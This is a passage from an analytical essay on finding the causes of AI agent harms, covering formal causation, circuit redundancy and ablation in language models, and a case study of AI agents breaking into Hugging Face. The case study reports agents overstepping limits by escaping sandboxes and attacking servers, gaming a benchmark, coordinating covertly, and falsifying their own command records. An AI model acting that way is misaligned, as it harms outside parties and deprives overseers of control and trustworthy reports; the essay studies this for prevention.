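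The rule can also mislead an investigator who stops at the first controller without a feasible action. In Lexington, Kentucky, in 2006, Comair Flight 5191 took off from the wrong runway, which was too short. According to the MIT slides, one person was handling both the tower and the radar. The local air traffic facility had too little overtime money for a second air traffic controller, and its requests for more staff had gone unanswered, so perhaps it could not have done better. The national office above it had told facilities verbally to use two air traffic controllers, but had not made this official policy or checked that they complied. That office had feasible actions even if the local facility did not, so the investigator has to check controllers at higher levels before she stops.

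Even then, she can't be sure that a second controller would have noticed the aircraft on the wrong runway, so she has to decide how likely an action must be to prevent the outcome before she counts it. She may also need to test controllers in groups. If either of two managers can release a risky product and both approve it, the rule leaves both out because either approval was enough. In the same way, removing one item at a time rules out both the document and the note in the leaked-file case.

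The result also depends on how the investigator describes the harm. In 1984, a worker at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, left out a safety disk while washing pipes, and the gas release that followed became the worst industrial accident in history. Leveson argues that the company had already removed so many protections to save money that some other small error would have caused a disaster if this one hadn't. If the harm is the release on that day, the worker could have prevented it by putting in the disk. If the harm is a major release at any time, the disk would only have delayed it, and the rule points to the managers who had switched off the refrigeration and postponed maintenance.

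## Whether there is only one smallest boundary

The leaked file case has two minimal sufficient sets and four minimal blocking sets, so an investigator who finds one minimal set could wrongly assume it is the only one. If she still expects a single answer, she might look for a stricter definition of cause that would let her pick one set. She might also object that the case is contrived because a document and a note happen to contain the same instruction, and that a real model has one mechanism for each thing it does.

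### What counts as the cause of one event

An actual cause is a cause of one particular event, such as this leak, as opposed to a general tendency, such as smoking causing cancer. Under the usual legal test, something is a cause if the event would not have happened without it. M, S and A pass this test, but D and N fail it because the leak would still have happened if only one of them had been missing.

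Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl dealt with such backups by applying the test under altered circumstances. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, compares the original version of their definition (2001), an updated version (2005) and his own modified version. In each, a set of conditions X is an actual cause of a harm if it meets three requirements:

- AC1: X and the harm both really happened.
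- AC2: the harm would not have happened if X had been different, perhaps with some other variables, W, held at chosen values.
- AC3: X is minimal, so no smaller part of it meets AC1 and AC2.

The versions differ in AC2. The original and updated versions let the investigator set W to values it didn't actually have, as long as the harm still happens when X keeps its actual value. The modified version lets her hold W only at its actual values.

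Under the original or updated version, she can test the document by supposing that the note is gone. The leak then depends on the document, so D is a cause, and N is a cause by the same reasoning. Under the modified version, she can't remove the note, because it was really there. She has to change both together, so the cause is {D, N}, and D is only part of a cause. M, S and A are causes under every version.

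The modified version, though stricter, therefore still gives four sets rather than one: {M}, {S}, {A} and {D, N}. These are exactly the minimal blocking sets, because the five conditions don't influence one another and holding some of them at their real values makes no difference.

Some of the disagreement is verbal. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) points out that if "part of a cause" means "cause", the modified and updated versions give different results in only three of Halpern's examples. In one of these, a company dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, another dumps 60, and 80 are enough to kill the fish. Under the modified version, only the first company is a cause. Under the updated version, the second is also a cause if the investigator allows the possibility that the first dumped, say, 50 kilograms, because the second company's 60 would then have been needed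 to kill the fish.

It also depends on how much detail she includes. Suppose the assistant reads the document first and sends the file before it ever consults the note. She can add a variable B, "the assistant acted on the note", which holds only if the note is present and the document is clean:

B = N ∧ ¬D

L = M ∧ S ∧ A ∧ (D ∨ B)

Here ¬ means "not". B was false on the day of the leak. If she holds B false and cleans the document, nothing leaks, so D is a cause by itself and N isn't part of any cause. But the new equations predict a leak in exactly the same combinations of the five conditions as the old equation, so she can't distinguish the two accounts by testing all 32 combinations. She needs a record of which instruction the assistant acted on.

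Halpern says he knows of no convincing way to show that any definition of causation is the right one, and judges definitions by how useful they are. Lawyers have an alternative, Richard Wright's NESS test, which *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) compares with the structural definition. A condition passes the test if it was a necessary element of a set of real conditions that was sufficient for the result. D passes because {M, S, A, D} was sufficient for the result and would not have been without D.

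### Degrees of responsibility

A yes-or-no definition treats M and D alike if it counts both as causes, even though changing M would have stopped the leak and changing D would not. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, express the difference as a number, using the original version of the definition. Let k be the smallest number of other conditions that somebody would have to change before the harm depended on the condition in question. Then

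degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

and anything that isn't a cause gets 0. The leak already depends on M, so k = 0 and M's degree is 1. It depends on D only after somebody removes the note, so k = 1 and D's degree is 1/2. S and A get 1, and N gets 1/2. If ten notes repeated the instruction instead of one, D's degree would fall to 1/11.

The measure also applies to the other versions. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) says it should depend on the size of the cause as well as on the number of other changes. Under the modified version, D belongs to a two-member cause that needs no other change, so D again gets 1/2. The same paper notes that the measure ignores how many different sets of changes would make a condition matter.

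An engineer can use these degrees to judge how well protected the harm is against a repair. They add up to 4, so they aren't shares of the blame. Chockler and Halpern suggest that no component of a fault-tolerant system should have a high degree of responsibility for its working. The advice is reversed for a harm, since changing a component with a degree of 1 is enough to prevent it, while a low degree means the harm has backups.

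The measure also leaves out intentions and knowledge. To account for knowledge, Chockler and Halpern define a degree of blame, which is the average degree of responsibility across the situations a person thought possible, weighted by how likely the person thought each one was. Suppose an administrator switched off approval believing there was a 1 in 20 chance that the other conditions for a leak held. Her degree of blame would be 1/20, even if her action's degree of responsibility was 1.

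### Several circuits for one behaviour

Experiments on neural networks can test the objection that backups are an invented coincidence. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute exclusive "or". They tried every possible circuit in it and found 85 that gave the right answer every time when run alone. On average, each circuit allowed about 536 different accounts of the logical steps its neurons performed.

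The researchers did not restrict this count to minimal circuits, so some of the 85 may contain others. But they report that choosing the sparsest circuit still left more than one explanation, and they question whether one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a quite different account. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, though only up to four tasks. A large language model has to do many things, so it may leave less room for alternative explanations than these networks do.

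Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The model had to complete sentences like "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with the right name. The team found one circuit, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. Each circuit had to work with all connections outside it set to zero. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and each chose the right name every time, but they shared only 96 connections, or 4.1 per cent of all the connections in either circuit.

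Removing either circuit from the model reduced accuracy to about 46 per cent, close to guessing, even though most of the other circuit remained. The few connections the two circuits share therefore seem important. Only 11 connections appeared in all 20 circuits found with the penalty, yet those 11 alone gave the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time. This looks like a common core, which weakens the paper's claim that the search reveals no privileged mechanism.

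Chen and colleagues then reduced the core to three connections, which were right 86.7 per cent of the time when run alone. Removing them from the otherwise complete model gave a striking result:

| Core connections removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one | 99.8–99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3–31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

This is overdetermination, with the same structure as the document and the note, but in a model that nobody designed to have it. A researcher who removes one connection at a time will conclude that none of the three is responsible. Among these three, the minimal blocking sets are the three pairs, and each connection has a degree of responsibility of 1/2 for the model's correct answers.

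Whether the core is indispensable depends on how broadly the researcher defines the task. When Chen and colleagues removed the core's three connections from circuits they had already found, average accuracy fell to 52.3 per cent. They then searched again with those connections banned and found no circuit that was right more than 80 per cent of the time. But when they split the sentences into two groups by the order of the names, they found good circuits without the core for each group. Requiring circuits to match more of the model's output can also narrow the choice of circuits. With another search method, circuits that only had to pick the right name overlapped by as little as 6 per cent, while those that had to match all the model's output probabilities overlapped by at least 34 per cent.

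Even the strict test of Bushnaq and colleagues, which requires a set to produce the behaviour whatever happens to the parts outside it, doesn't guarantee a single answer. In the leaked-file example, {M, S, A, D} passes because the file leaks with or without the note, and {M, S, A, N} passes in the same way.

How much uniqueness matters depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues accept that an explanation may be good enough if it predicts behaviour and helps people control it. Someone choosing a repair needs only one blocking set that works, and benefits from having several to choose from. Naming "the" mechanism is a stronger claim, and it needs evidence that no other set would work.

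### Every subset of twelve neurons

Researchers often show that a group of neurons matters by changing the whole group and watching the model's answer change. The AI company Goodfire, for instance, changed a model's answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba" by removing 18 neurons. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asks how much of such a group is necessary. A group of 12 neurons has 2¹² = 4,096 subsets, few enough to test them all.

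The main experiment used three models with one to two billion parameters and a set of two-step questions. For example, to say who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, a model must get from the film to Simba and then from Simba to Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and set their activity to what it was when the model answered only the first step. The effect is the fall in the score of "Scar" relative to "Simba", divided by the original gap between the two scores. An effect above 1 means the model now scores "Simba" higher.

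| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions where all 12 neurons change the answer | 10 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| Size of the smallest subset that changes it | 1 to 6 | 1 to 8 | 1 to 7 |
| Of those questions, number with two separate subsets that each change it | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |
| Median effect on the original question | 1.52 | 1.89 | 1.82 |
| Median effect on other questions | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.11 |

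Twelve random neurons never changed an answer. The full group was rarely needed to change one, and in many cases either of two subsets with no neurons in common was enough. The effects carried over well to rewordings of the same question but poorly to different questions, which makes it harder to explain many incidents with one small group of neurons.

Separate subsets were more common when the model was unsure. They existed for 13 of the 15 questions with a small original gap and 4 of the 13 with a large one, though Yavuz chose the cutoff after seeing some of the results. Presumably, when a model is close to changing its answer, any of many different small changes is enough to change it.

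All these sets are minimal only among the 12 chosen neurons. Yavuz selected neurons mostly for their individual effects, which could miss neurons that matter only in combination, and alternative sets may exist elsewhere in the model. The first version of the analysis checked minimality by removing one neuron at a time. Yavuz replaced this with a check of every smaller subset, because a set can fail when one member is removed but still work when two are, as Hadad and colleagues' toy network illustrates.

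A second experiment shows how much the choice of replacement value can matter. Qwen3-0.6B answered ten questions about capital cities, each with two options. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the gap between the right and wrong options by 27 per cent, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. Zeroing the selected neurons also reduced the gap on reworded and new questions. By the usual standards, Yavuz had found neurons that help the model name capitals.

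But replacing the neurons' activity with values from other capital questions had almost no effect, because each neuron's activity was nearly the same for every question. It typically differed from its average by 0.12, and its usual size was 2.53, so setting it to zero moved it about twenty times as far as changing the question did. The model depended on this steady signal, but there was no sign that it was specific to Paris. A researcher who uses zeros would therefore include these neurons in the boundary, while one who uses values from other questions would leave them out.

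### Whether models repair themselves

Ablation can also make a component look less important than it is. When researchers delete a component, later ones often seem to compensate, and the behaviour partly survives. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that this apparent self-repair occurs because the later components were already working against the deleted one, and deletion only stops that opposition rather than switching on spare parts.

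They studied four models, with seven to nine billion parameters, that judged whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that was otherwise the same. If a component's activity is a on the statement being tested and a′ on its partner, they describe any replacement value v as a dose:

λ(v) = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a), where m = (a + a′) / 2

At λ = 1, the component has its normal activity. At λ = 0, its activity no longer differs between the two statements, and at λ = −1, it has the partner's activity.

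Suppose a component has activity 5 on a true statement and 3 on its false partner. Setting it to zero gives λ = −4 for the true statement, far beyond a complete reversal, and λ = +4 for the false one, which exaggerates the normal signal. A researcher who thinks she has removed the component has pushed it hard in opposite directions on the two statements. Replacing the activity with its average, or with a value from another input, also gives a dose that varies between statements and depends on the data.

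Ahmad and colleagues next measured how much each later component supported the model's answer as they varied the dose. The contribution was close to a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

A component with a negative γ is a counterweight. For example, a component with own = 1 and γ = −3 contributes −2 in the normal model, which works against the answer, and +1 at λ = 0. Someone who sees only these two points will think that the component changed to compensate, though it follows the same rule throughout.

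Sixty-eight of 81 later components had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those 68 were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at two intermediate doses with a median error of 9 per cent of a component's range. The researchers picked components whose weights are linked to words about truth and falsehood, so the proportion may not hold for whole models. They tested only one kind of question, with a one-word answer, and the straight line holds only for doses between −1 and +1. In GPT-2's name task, seven of the ten attention heads they could test also followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights.

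The difference between a backup and a counterweight affects any search for a minimal set. Removing an idle backup from an undamaged model should do nothing, while removing a counterweight should strengthen the answer. Adding a counterweight to a set that produces the behaviour can also stop that behaviour, so the search has to test combinations.

### When the harm is a rate

So far each set either produces the harm or doesn't, but an agent may leak a file on one run and not on the next. Suppose a company tests two repairs to its office assistant, a better model and a better harness, with 100 runs of each combination:

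| Repair | Harmful runs | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | – |
| Model only | 4 | 36 |
| Harness only | 2 | 38 |
| Both | 0 | 40 |

The reductions from each repair alone add up to 74, although there were only 40 harmful runs to prevent. The repairs interact, meaning that each prevents far fewer harmful runs if the other is already in place. If the runs use the same 100 tasks, the simplest explanation is that either repair alone would have prevented 34 of the harmful runs, only the model repair would have prevented another 2, and only the harness repair would have prevented the remaining 4.

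The supplier of the model and the team that maintains the harness may both want to know their share of the 40 harms. The Shapley value averages what each repair adds over every possible order of repairs. The model repair prevents 36 harms if it comes first and 40 − 38 = 2 if second. The harness repair prevents 38 if it comes first and 40 − 36 = 4 if second.

model's share = (36 + 2) / 2 = 19

harness's share = (38 + 4) / 2 = 21

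The shares add up to 40, which makes them convenient for dividing credit or cost. Järviniemi and colleagues averaged in the same way to compare their two groups of factors. But the model's share of 19 does not correspond to 19 particular runs in which the model was the real culprit. The calculation credits each repair with the harms that only that repair would have prevented, then splits the other 34 equally. People may agree to the equal split because they think it fair, but no test of the assistant could confirm or refute it.

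The shares also depend on how finely the repairs are divided. Suppose an engineer notices that the harness repair consists of two checks, and that either check alone works as well as both. If she counts the checks separately, there are three repairs and six possible orders. The model repair prevents 36 harms in each of the two orders where it comes first and 2 in each of the other four, for an average of 13⅓. Each check also gets 13⅓. The model's share falls from 19 to 13⅓, even though the assistant and the test results haven't changed.

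What counts as a minimal blocking set also depends on how much harm the company decides to tolerate. If it accepts no harmful runs in the test, it needs both repairs. If it accepts up to three in 100, the harness repair is the only minimal set. If it accepts up to five, either repair is enough on its own.

### How much a clean test can show

The zero in the last row doesn't mean that the harm is impossible. If the true rate of harm is p and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no harm in 100 runs is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. The highest rate still compatible with this result at 95 per cent confidence is the one that makes the chance equal to 5 per cent:

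(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.0295

The true rate could therefore be as high as about 3 per cent. At that rate, an assistant that handles 10,000 tasks a day would cause about 300 leaks a day. To lower that limit to 1 in 1,000, the company would need about 3,000 runs without a leak. Repeating one task with the same document wouldn't be enough, because those runs would provide little evidence about other documents.

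Small differences between repairs are also uncertain. Two harmful runs in 100 are compatible with a true rate between about 0.2 and 7 per cent, and four with a rate between about 1 and 10 per cent. The company therefore can't conclude that the harness repair is better than the model repair, and its choice at a tolerance of three in 100 may be due to chance. Each additional part doubles the number of combinations to test. Yavuz could test thousands because each needed only a brief calculation, but a full agent run may take minutes or hours.

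### Stating a claim of minimality

A useful claim of minimality has to include enough information for somebody else to repeat the test. For the office assistant, it would need these entries:

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Outcome | A confidential file reaches an outside address |
| Baseline | The original model and harness, with the planted instruction present |
| Permitted interventions | Replacing the model, the harness or both |
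| Level of detail | The model and the harness each count as one part |
| Tolerance | At most 5 harmful runs in 100 |
| Number of runs | 100 independent runs of each combination |

On these terms, the model repair and the harness repair are each a minimal blocking set in the test results. The company would still need more runs to say with 95 per cent confidence that either repair keeps the true rate below 5 per cent.

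## The Hugging Face intrusion as a test of the positions

After a real incident, investigators can rarely run every combination of model and harness a hundred times, so they have to reason from a single occurrence. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident involved two models, an unusual training history, a shared server, faulty test questions and several decisions by OpenAI's staff, so it can be used to support almost any choice of boundary.

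Two detailed reports came out on 26 August 2026. In one, OpenAI described its own systems and decisions. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), examined what the agents did and wrote. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

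### What happened

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether an AI system can turn a software vulnerability into a working attack. In each task, the agent must use a given vulnerability to attack a target program, and prove it succeeded by retrieving a "flag", a piece of data hidden in the target. OpenAI ran each agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no direct internet access. The agents could install software from a shared package server, which ran a product called Artifactory.

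From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of these agents, which were supposed to have no contact with one another. The next day, some of them began leaving messages for each other on the package server. About 1,200 agents eventually used this improvised message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. Agents also found a way to reach the internet through the server.

On 10 July, an agent found Hugging Face users' login credentials exposed in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Early on 11 July, the same agent uploaded a dataset that made one of Hugging Face's servers disclose confidential data. That afternoon, another agent ran its own commands on that server. About 700 agents joined the attack, and within 13 hours of those first commands they had administrative access to several groups of Hugging Face's computers. They later downloaded four private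 code repositories.

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruders reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts. The company's later technical timeline, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), reconstructs about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Of these, 7,677 took place on 11 July, according to the daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

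### How far to trust the evidence

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They received about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, which included the agents' written reasoning. This was too much to read in the time, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. One of these analysis agents missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another failed to make clear that a code submission with an innocent-looking description was malicious. Wijk and colleagues noticed no deliberate lies, but they aren't confident they would have caught any.

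Some of the transcripts are also inaccurate. In at least 96 of them, about 7 per cent, an agent had interfered with the record of its own commands, for example by making a command appear to return something it hadn't. The cases Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests, and more careful falsification would have been harder to find.

OpenAI chose the dates that the outside investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards worked or how OpenAI handled the incident, so the evidence on those subjects comes mostly from OpenAI. The investigators also couldn't run the research model that did most of the damage, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. That was a sensible precaution, but it meant they couldn't replay even one agent's run with something changed.

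The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that in July METR asked AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the worst ones. METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions. In a root-cause investigation, researchers would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned changes would deal with the cause. They would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar episodes. METR suggests ablating parts of the training data in the most thorough investigations, and expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. In August, METR's staff had less access than this. They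 had transcripts and spoke to nine OpenAI researchers, but they had neither the main model nor its training data.

### The two models and their training

About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to customers. These percentages cover only the agents that attacked, so they don't show whether agents on the research model were more likely to join. If OpenAI had launched 19 agents on the research model for every one on GPT-5.6 Sol, the split would be the same even if agents on both models were equally likely to join.

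The actions of the GPT-5.6 Sol agents are more informative. One of them reproduced the method for running commands on Hugging Face's servers, and others read parts of private datasets. On 19 July, agents running on a third model regained administrator access to OpenAI's package server with keys that earlier agents had left there. The willingness to break in was therefore not limited to one model's weights. Removing the research model might still have prevented the intrusion, because the GPT-5.6 Sol agents took credentials and methods from a board that the research model's agents had built.

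OpenAI searched the reasoning its models wrote during training to find where the behaviour came from. In one exercise, an agent had to set the time on a social media post, but the interface had no control for this. The agent explored its environment, gave itself full administrative rights and changed the time directly. It received a reward, which makes a model more likely to act similarly again. OpenAI found that such out-of-scope probing became more frequent over one of the training runs behind the research model. Unauthorised communication between agents stayed at roughly the same rate, but serious cases, such as sharing data that other agents were not supposed to have, rose sharply.

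These trends suggest that training taught the behaviour, but a model also becomes more capable during training and might probe more successfully for that reason alone. Training the model again without the rewarded episodes, the kind of ablation METR proposed, would test which explanation is right.

The training history also makes it harder to separate the model from its harness. Agents in training had been using the package server to exchange notes and reach the internet since May, and OpenAI trained the research model during that period. A weakness in the server may therefore have helped shape the weights. If so, rebuilding the server in July would have corrected the harness without removing what the model had already learned.

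### Impossible tasks and an imagined check

In OpenAI's evaluations, no model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks. These are 22 per cent of the benchmark, but they were 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a task that some model had solved:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

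Part of this effect may come from how long the agents could work. OpenAI found that an agent was more likely to join the board the longer it could work, and an agent with an impossible task could not finish by solving it. Shorter runs might have prevented some of the trouble even with the faulty tasks left in.

The benchmark's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks are impossible, which would be about 270 to 360 tasks. OpenAI's figure of 198 is lower, but it counts tasks that no model had answered correctly. Wijk and colleagues call a task impossible if nobody can attack the target through the specified vulnerability. A model can sometimes get the right flag by another route, and OpenAI's version of the benchmark didn't check which route an agent had used, so an impossible task could still count as solved. Some unsolved tasks may also be possible but very hard, which would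 narrow the gap between the figures.

Agents could have finished their tasks dishonestly without accessing Hugging Face. Within hours of the board's creation, they had worked out how the benchmark generated its flags, so they could produce the right one for any task. But under their instructions, an agent would fail if it used anything other than the specified vulnerability. The agents had also found the paper describing the benchmark and concluded from it that an automated scorer would read their transcripts to check. OpenAI had never set up such a check. Wijk and colleagues believe the agents could have achieved perfect scores by simply submitting the flags.

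The false belief therefore helps to explain the intrusion. If the agents had known that nobody would check their methods, many would probably have submitted the flags and stopped. The intrusion might then not have happened, but the original fault would have remained, because the agents would still have cheated and OpenAI would have recorded abilities that its models didn't have.

### What the agents were looking for

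OpenAI describes the intrusion as reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward in a way the designers did not intend. On this account, the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues found that information about the scorer was the more important aim. They took 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and had an AI system label the reasons in each agent's transcript. Ninety-seven showed an interest in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 in helping other agents. The scorer was the main reason for about 60 agents, and solutions or records were the main reason for about 30. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check the labels carefully, and they note that the two aims overlap, since an agent might want another agent's records to learn how the scorer worked.

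In both accounts the agents were trying to get a passing score by cheating, but the accounts suggest different fixes. If the agents wanted solutions, OpenAI could protect future tests by keeping the solutions off any site that agents might reach. That would do little to stop an agent that already has the flag and wants to make it look honestly earned. Both accounts also depend heavily on the agents' written reasoning, which isn't always reliable.

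### The server, the internet and the missing safeguards

The package server gave the agents a message board and a way onto the internet. The board made the attack much larger. Of the 533 agents that had been on it for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent soon joined. Agents shared tools and credentials, and some ruined their own chances of completing a task to run experiments that might help the others. The board may not have been necessary for the first break-in, since agents had reached the internet about 16 hours before anyone posted a message on the rebuilt server. However, the agent that found the Hugging Face credentials seems to have been following up a request on the board.

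Cutting off the internet would have protected Hugging Face more certainly than any other single change, but in practice it would have taken many changes. Although the internet connection is a single part in a simple diagram, removing it from a real network means finding every route. OpenAI blocked the routes it knew about on 5 and 6 July, and by 8 July agents had found another. They then took over a sandbox that a customer of Modal, a cloud company, had left open to the public, which gave them a more convenient connection. Fixing Hugging Face's own defences would also have taken more than one change, because agents found more than one weakness in how its servers handled uploaded datasets.

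OpenAI had deliberately switched off the classifiers that stop its released models from helping with dangerous cyber activity. Wijk and colleagues did not test whether the classifiers would have prevented the attack, but think they would probably have blocked many of the actions. The classifiers would also have blocked the legitimate test, because every ExploitGym task asks for a working attack, so OpenAI can't measure what its models can do while the classifiers are on.

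A monitor that reads the agents' reasoning and alerts staff would let the test continue. OpenAI says the monitor it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about cheating, but an alert helps only if somebody acts on it. In June, staff received an alert about an earlier run and let the run continue.

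### The hundredfold claim

The closest thing to an ablation is an evaluation OpenAI built after the incident to measure how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. In its report, OpenAI says the rate can fall more than 100-fold with its production harness and system prompt, the standing instructions a released product gives the model. OpenAI makes this claim for both ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product. It calls the Codex result preliminary and compares it with results from the shorter, more generic prompts it uses to evaluate research models.

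If the result holds, it is strong evidence for a boundary wider than the model, because the weights stay the same. But OpenAI changed the harness and the prompt together and doesn't report separate results for them. The Codex prompt encourages the model to stay within bounds, and Järviniemi and colleagues found that such instructions had some of the largest effects on unsanctioned behaviour. The prompt may therefore account for most of the fall. The production harness may also give the model fewer tools or less time. OpenAI also doesn't give the rates, the number of runs, the model it tested or the number of tasks that agents still completed. "Can fall" might describe the best result rather than a typical one.

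Even a true 100-fold reduction gives limited protection when many agents run at once. Suppose 10,000 agents each have a 1 per cent chance of breaking out, independently of one another, so that about 100 of them do. After the reduction, each has a chance of 0.01 per cent. The chance that at least one breaks out is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000 ≈ 63%

In July, one agent's discovery was enough to bring in hundreds of others within hours.

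### An accidental test of the leading agents

Someone looking for one decisive agent might choose the founder of the main board, the agent that found the credentials or the one that first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. Some evidence of how much such agents mattered comes from about 01:30 on 12 July, when a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including some of the most important coordinators. All eleven of the agents that Wijk and colleagues' AI analysis had ranked highest were gone by early that day. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process ended the runs, but they don't know what it was.

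The attack continued on 12 July but slowed to 3,892 actions in Hugging Face's timeline, about half the previous day's number. The remaining agents collected more credentials that afternoon and downloaded private source code that night. By then they no longer needed the coordinators, though removing the coordinators two days earlier might have had a greater effect. The founder of the main board was not essential to communication either, because other agents had started a smaller board about five hours before. The earliest-repair rule works poorly here because, if one agent's step had been corrected, another agent could often have taken the same step.

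### Who could have acted, and when

People had several chances to intervene, beginning well before July.

| Date | Who | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team at OpenAI | Saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | OpenAI's on-call staff | Traced an alert to an ExploitGym run that was using the server as a message board, and advised that the run need not stop |
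| 5 July | OpenAI's incident responders | Found that agents had administrator control of the server, and took it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI | Resumed cyber evaluations with a rebuilt server |
| 13 July | Hugging Face | Shut the remaining agents out and contacted Modal about the sandbox |
| 19 July | OpenAI | Began stopping the ExploitGym runs after a new alert |
| 20 July | OpenAI | Connected its agents to the intrusion, told Hugging Face and blocked the benchmark from running |
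| 23 July | OpenAI | Reported that it had shut down all work with the research model's family, and locked away the weights |
| 25 July | OpenAI | Stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it |

After the advice of 27 June, agents kept working on a server they had controlled since the previous day. This ended only when their activity crashed the server on 4 July. The responders then dealt with the weakness they had found, removed the shared login and rebuilt the server. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the message board at this point or understand how significant the agents' communication was. Its on-call staff had identified a board eight days earlier. In Leveson's terms, the feedback existed but did not reach the controllers who needed it.

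The decision to resume on 7 July was therefore based on incomplete information. OpenAI had repaired a server, but the impossible tasks, the long runs and the persistent model remained. Keeping the evaluations paused was feasible and would have prevented this intrusion, so under the stopping rule for CAST, whoever approved the restart is inside the boundary. OpenAI accepts that it could have responded faster to some of the early signals.

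Hugging Face contained the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the intrusion, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether any OpenAI data had been affected. OpenAI's responders discovered their company's connection to the attack on 20 July, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. OpenAI's shutdowns came too late to stop this intrusion, but they limited what the same models could do next.

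### A systems problem or an alignment problem?

On one reading, the intrusion was a systems problem. OpenAI gave persistent agents tasks they could not complete, days to try, and a shared server that other agents had already taken over once. A cyber evaluation measures how well a model can break into systems, so its containment has to hold against a model that is trying to do so. Agents running on more than one model took part, which suggests that a different model would not have been safe in the same setting. OpenAI's production settings seem to reduce the behaviour greatly without changing the weights. OpenAI could also have isolated the agents, removed faulty tasks and acted on the June alert without any new understanding of what happens inside a model.

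The alternative is that the intrusion was an alignment problem, meaning that the models pursued something their developer did not want. The environment gave the agents an opportunity, but they often wrote that the attack was outside their task and then carried on. One agent reasoned that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. An AI search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none of them did so. Yet agents could observe a limit. When one suggested emailing the owner of a private dataset, another objected that this would be social engineering, and the first dropped the idea. On this reading, better containment does not fix the underlying problem. OpenAI closed one route in early July and the agents found another, whereas a model that kept to its task would not have used an open route.

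The two readings are compatible. Perhaps either a better-behaved model or a sound environment would have been enough to prevent the harm in July. The model and the environment would then each be a blocking set, and no one could tell from a record of one incident which was the "real" cause.

A factorial experiment, which tests every combination of several changes, could show whether this is so. Researchers would need a closed copy of the environment, with a simulated internet and a simulated company to attack. They could vary five things:

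| Part | As in July | Changed |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Includes the rewarded probing | Repeated without those episodes |
| System prompt | Short research prompt | Production prompt |
| Rest of the harness | Research version | Production version |
| Tasks | Some are impossible | All are solvable |
| Package server | Shared by all agents | Separate for each agent |

Unlike OpenAI's comparison, this design separates the prompt from the harness. Resolving the main dispute depends on what happens when the researchers change only the training, and when they change everything except the training.

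| If the problem lies in | Original model, July environment | Retrained model, July environment | Original model, changed environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The environment | Frequent attacks | Frequent attacks | Few attacks |
| The model | Frequent attacks | Few attacks | Frequent attacks, by new routes |
| The combination | Frequent attacks | Few attacks | Few attacks |

OpenAI's hundredfold result is relevant to the last column and is evidence against the position in the second row, at least for agents working alone. Deciding between the positions in the first and third rows requires the retrained model.

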